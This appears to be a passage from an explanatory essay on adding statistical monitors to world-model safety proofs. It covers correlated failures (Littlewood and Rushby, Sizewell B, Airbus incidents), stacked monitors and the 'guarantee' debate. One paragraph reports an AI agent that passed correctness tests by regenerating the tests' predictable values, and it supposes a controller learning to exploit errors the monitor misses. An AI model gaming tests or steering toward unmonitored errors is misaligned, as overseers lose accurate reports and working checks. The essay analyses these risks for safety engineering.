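The original proof holds only if the model is accurate at every step. With a monitor, the guarantee also holds when the model is wrong in any way that satisfies the five assumptions, so it covers more worlds.

The new assumptions may also be easier to check. Engineers can test whether the locked wheels hold by pulling on the robot with the force of the strongest gust possible in the building, without knowing how the wind varies from move to move.

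How much this helps depends on how likely each kind of world is. Suppose the engineers give the model a 90 per cent chance of being accurate, and an 8 per cent chance of being wrong in a way that the five assumptions cover. The remaining 2 per cent is for everything else. The proof risk is 0.4 per cent, and the total risk in the covered cases is at most 5 per cent. Leaving aside false alarms, the probability of harm is then at most

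0.90 × 0.4% + 0.08 × 5% + 2% ≈ 2.8%.

Without the monitor, the bound would be about 10.4 per cent. Most of the 2.8 per cent comes from worlds in which the monitor's theorems don't apply, so a better statistical test would hardly reduce it.

The weak point is the prior probability of each case, which the engineers have to estimate before the run. They can draw on experience with earlier systems. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* uses such experience to estimate the chance that new software is free of faults. If 30 earlier world models had all stayed accurate in operation, engineers could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in ten such models fail. Showing that fewer than one in a thousand fail would take about 3,000 models. The earlier models would also have to be comparable with the new one, and someone would have to have noticed any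 failure.

### When two probabilities may be multiplied

Without these estimates, multiplying the model's chance of being wrong by the monitor's miss rate may not give the true chance of an undetected error. For example, if the model has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong and the monitor misses 20 per cent of errors, the product is 2 per cent. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) examines when such a product is valid.

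Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. The station has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim it has no faults. It was allowed to fail on at most one demand in a thousand. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

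Multiplying the failure probabilities of two systems usually underestimates the chance that both fail. Suppose one demand in ten is hard, and each system fails on 1 per cent of the hard demands and none of the others. Each system then fails on one demand in a thousand, so the product is one in a million. But both fail on 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 of demands, or one in 100,000. When one system fails, the demand must be hard, so the other is more likely to fail too. The correct formula adds a covariance to the product, and Littlewood and Rushby note that engineers typically don't know its value.

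The product is a valid upper bound if the second system is "possibly perfect", meaning that it may be incapable of failing. Let p be the probability that the first system fails on a given demand, and q the probability that the second is not perfect. The reactor stays on only if the first system fails and the second is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby make the worst-case assumption that an imperfect second system fails whenever the first does. Whether the second system is perfect doesn't change from one demand to the next, so it gives no information about whether the first will fail on a given demand. The probability that both fail is therefore at most p × q. If p is one in a thousand and q is one in a hundred, the bound is one in 100,000.

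This argument treats p and q as known numbers, but engineers have only beliefs about them. If the first system fails a test, they may suspect that the designers of both systems misunderstood the requirements. Littlewood and Rushby put all such common causes into a single probability C, and assume that the reactor's protection is certain to fail if there is one. The bound becomes

C + (1 − C) × p × q.

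They suggest one in 100,000 as a plausible value for C, which doubles the total in the example. If engineers reduced both p and q to one in 10,000, the product would fall to one in 100 million, but the total would still be just over one in 100,000. British assessors often refuse to accept any claim below about one in 10,000 or one in 100,000, which allows for doubts of this kind.

In *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) calculate a bound on the failure probability when engineers know nothing about how their beliefs about p and q are related. Suppose they are 95 per cent confident that p is below one in 100,000, and 95 per cent confident that q is below one in a hundred. The product of these limits is one in ten million, but the proved bound is about 5 per cent, because in the worst case there is a 5 per cent chance that both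 beliefs are wrong together and the system always fails. If the engineers are also certain that p is at most one in a thousand and q at most one in ten, the bound falls to no more than one in 100,000.

### Why a monitor of the world is not "possibly perfect"

Littlewood and Rushby extend their analysis to a main system with a monitor. The rate of undetected failures is at most M + F × q, where M is the rate of failures caused by parts that the two share, such as sensors, F is the main system's failure rate, and q is the probability that the monitor is imperfect. If M is small and q is one in a thousand, the monitor catches nearly all of the main system's failures.

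A monitor is perfect if it correctly checks the condition its designers chose, even if that condition is a poor sign of danger. Littlewood and Rushby don't apply the word "perfect" to the conditions themselves, which they call "internal models of an external reality".

American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, stalled repeatedly in 1997. A monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, but the monitor, working exactly as specified, triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main instruments while they were trying to recover.

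A statistical monitor of a world model can miss departures from the model even if its code is flawless, so engineers have to treat its miss probability γ like the failure probability of a fallible system.

Suppose reviewers check a world model before deployment and a monitor tests it afterwards. Nine in ten errors are obvious, and each defence misses 1 per cent of these. The rest are subtle, and each defence misses 90 per cent of them. Each therefore misses about 10 per cent of all errors. About 8 per cent of errors escape both defences, almost all of them subtle, whereas multiplying the two overall miss rates gives only 1 per cent. Engineers could avoid this underestimate by measuring γ on errors that earlier reviews had missed, instead of errors researchers introduced for an experiment.

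Optimisation can strengthen the dependence. Krentsel and colleagues describe an AI agent asked to speed up a database. The agent made the database six times faster and passed every correctness test by regenerating the test's predictable values instead of storing them. A controller trained to score well in a world model may similarly find and exploit the model's errors. If its training also penalises alarms, it may favour the errors the monitor misses.

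Efforts to prevent false alarms can also tie a monitor to the system it checks. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 lost power over Europe because their fuel tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the transfer of fuel, and the one in charge could no longer send commands to the pumps. A separate unit could detect low fuel, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its signal unless both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby, who think the designers probably wanted to avoid false alarms, would have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks. This condition comes from the aircraft's safety argument, and monitoring it could have given a warning much earlier in the flight.

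Bensalem and colleagues doubt that a neural network can be possibly perfect, because its failures are too easy to find. They propose a monitor that groups the network's recorded behaviour into regions of mostly right or mostly wrong decisions. The monitor accepts new decisions that fall in a good region and rejects those that fall in a bad one. One statistical bound limits the error within each region, and another concerns how often new inputs fall in any of these regions. Bensalem and colleagues leave combining the two bounds to future work. Both bounds depend on the distribution of inputs in operation, so this approach also needs representative data.

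### Monitoring the monitor

Designers who doubt a monitor's sensors can add a second monitor to check them, and a third to check the second. But any stack of monitors is a rule for turning observations into alarms, so the whole stack also fails in the world with the collapsing floor. With ten monitors, each with an α of 0.5 per cent, the probability of harm in that world is still at least 95 per cent.

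Another monitor is most useful when it relies on something simpler than what it checks. This works well for proofs. Rushby points out in *Architecture, Arguments, and Confidence* that a proof checker is a monitor of a more complicated theorem prover. The trusted core of one prover, HOL Light, has only about 400 lines of code. Even so, it contained two bugs that could have let it accept a false theorem, and its developers have since verified it.

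Rushby also considers how to keep the probability that a monitor is imperfect below one in a thousand. He allows about a tenth of this for faults in the proof tools, and most of the rest for mistakes in translating the safety claims into formal language. Better proof checkers can't correct those mistakes, because they check only the translated claims.

Claims about the world are harder to reduce to something simple. A second thermometer can check the first, but both may be wrong if they hang in the same draught. Krentsel and colleagues likewise say that AI reviewers can't eliminate the risk if they all work from the same incomplete requirements and model. At some point, the engineers have to accept an assumption on evidence from outside the monitoring system, such as a load test of the floor.

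### The dispute over the word "guarantee"

Several recent papers accept that the condition will remain. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* disclaims unconditional guarantees and holds that safety conclusions should stay conditional on stated assumptions. If current evidence doesn't support an assumption, the system should look for more information, change its plan, wait or decline to act. Bensalem and colleagues consider it infeasible to guarantee no failures in an uncertain environment, so they aim for a statistical guarantee. Krentsel and colleagues want people to keep revising the model with evidence from deployment.

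Critics think the name "guaranteed safe AI" promises too much. They doubt that anyone can build a useful model with reliable error margins for something as open-ended as human conversation. In their view, advocates point to well-understood systems to show that the approach is feasible, but to advanced AI in general to show that it is important. Some welcome runtime monitoring but say it would be pointless for anyone who believed in the guarantee.

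Defenders reply that a model can be reliable without being exact. It might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, and a monitor can add protection if that prediction is wrong. They add that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and theirs at least makes them explicit. Some limit their claims to fields with a solid scientific basis, such as power grids and supply chains, and exclude chatbots. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety by design in its research agenda, but says formal models of an AI system's effects on its environment "remain challenging to construct".

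A monitor is worth adding to a safety proof unless engineers are extremely sure of their model. Littlewood and Rushby accept that a monitor is redundant if the safety argument is sound, but its purpose is to protect against flaws in that argument. In an earlier example, a monitor's false alarms added 0.05 percentage points to the risk. If a wrong model would always lead to harm without the monitor, and the monitor prevents half of that harm, it makes the system safer unless the engineers are more than 99.9 per cent sure that the model is accurate.

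The critics have a stronger case about the word "guarantee". The defenders' inexact model also moves the proof's condition rather than removing it. A prediction of "below 50 degrees" is easier to justify than an exact forecast, but a fire would make both wrong.
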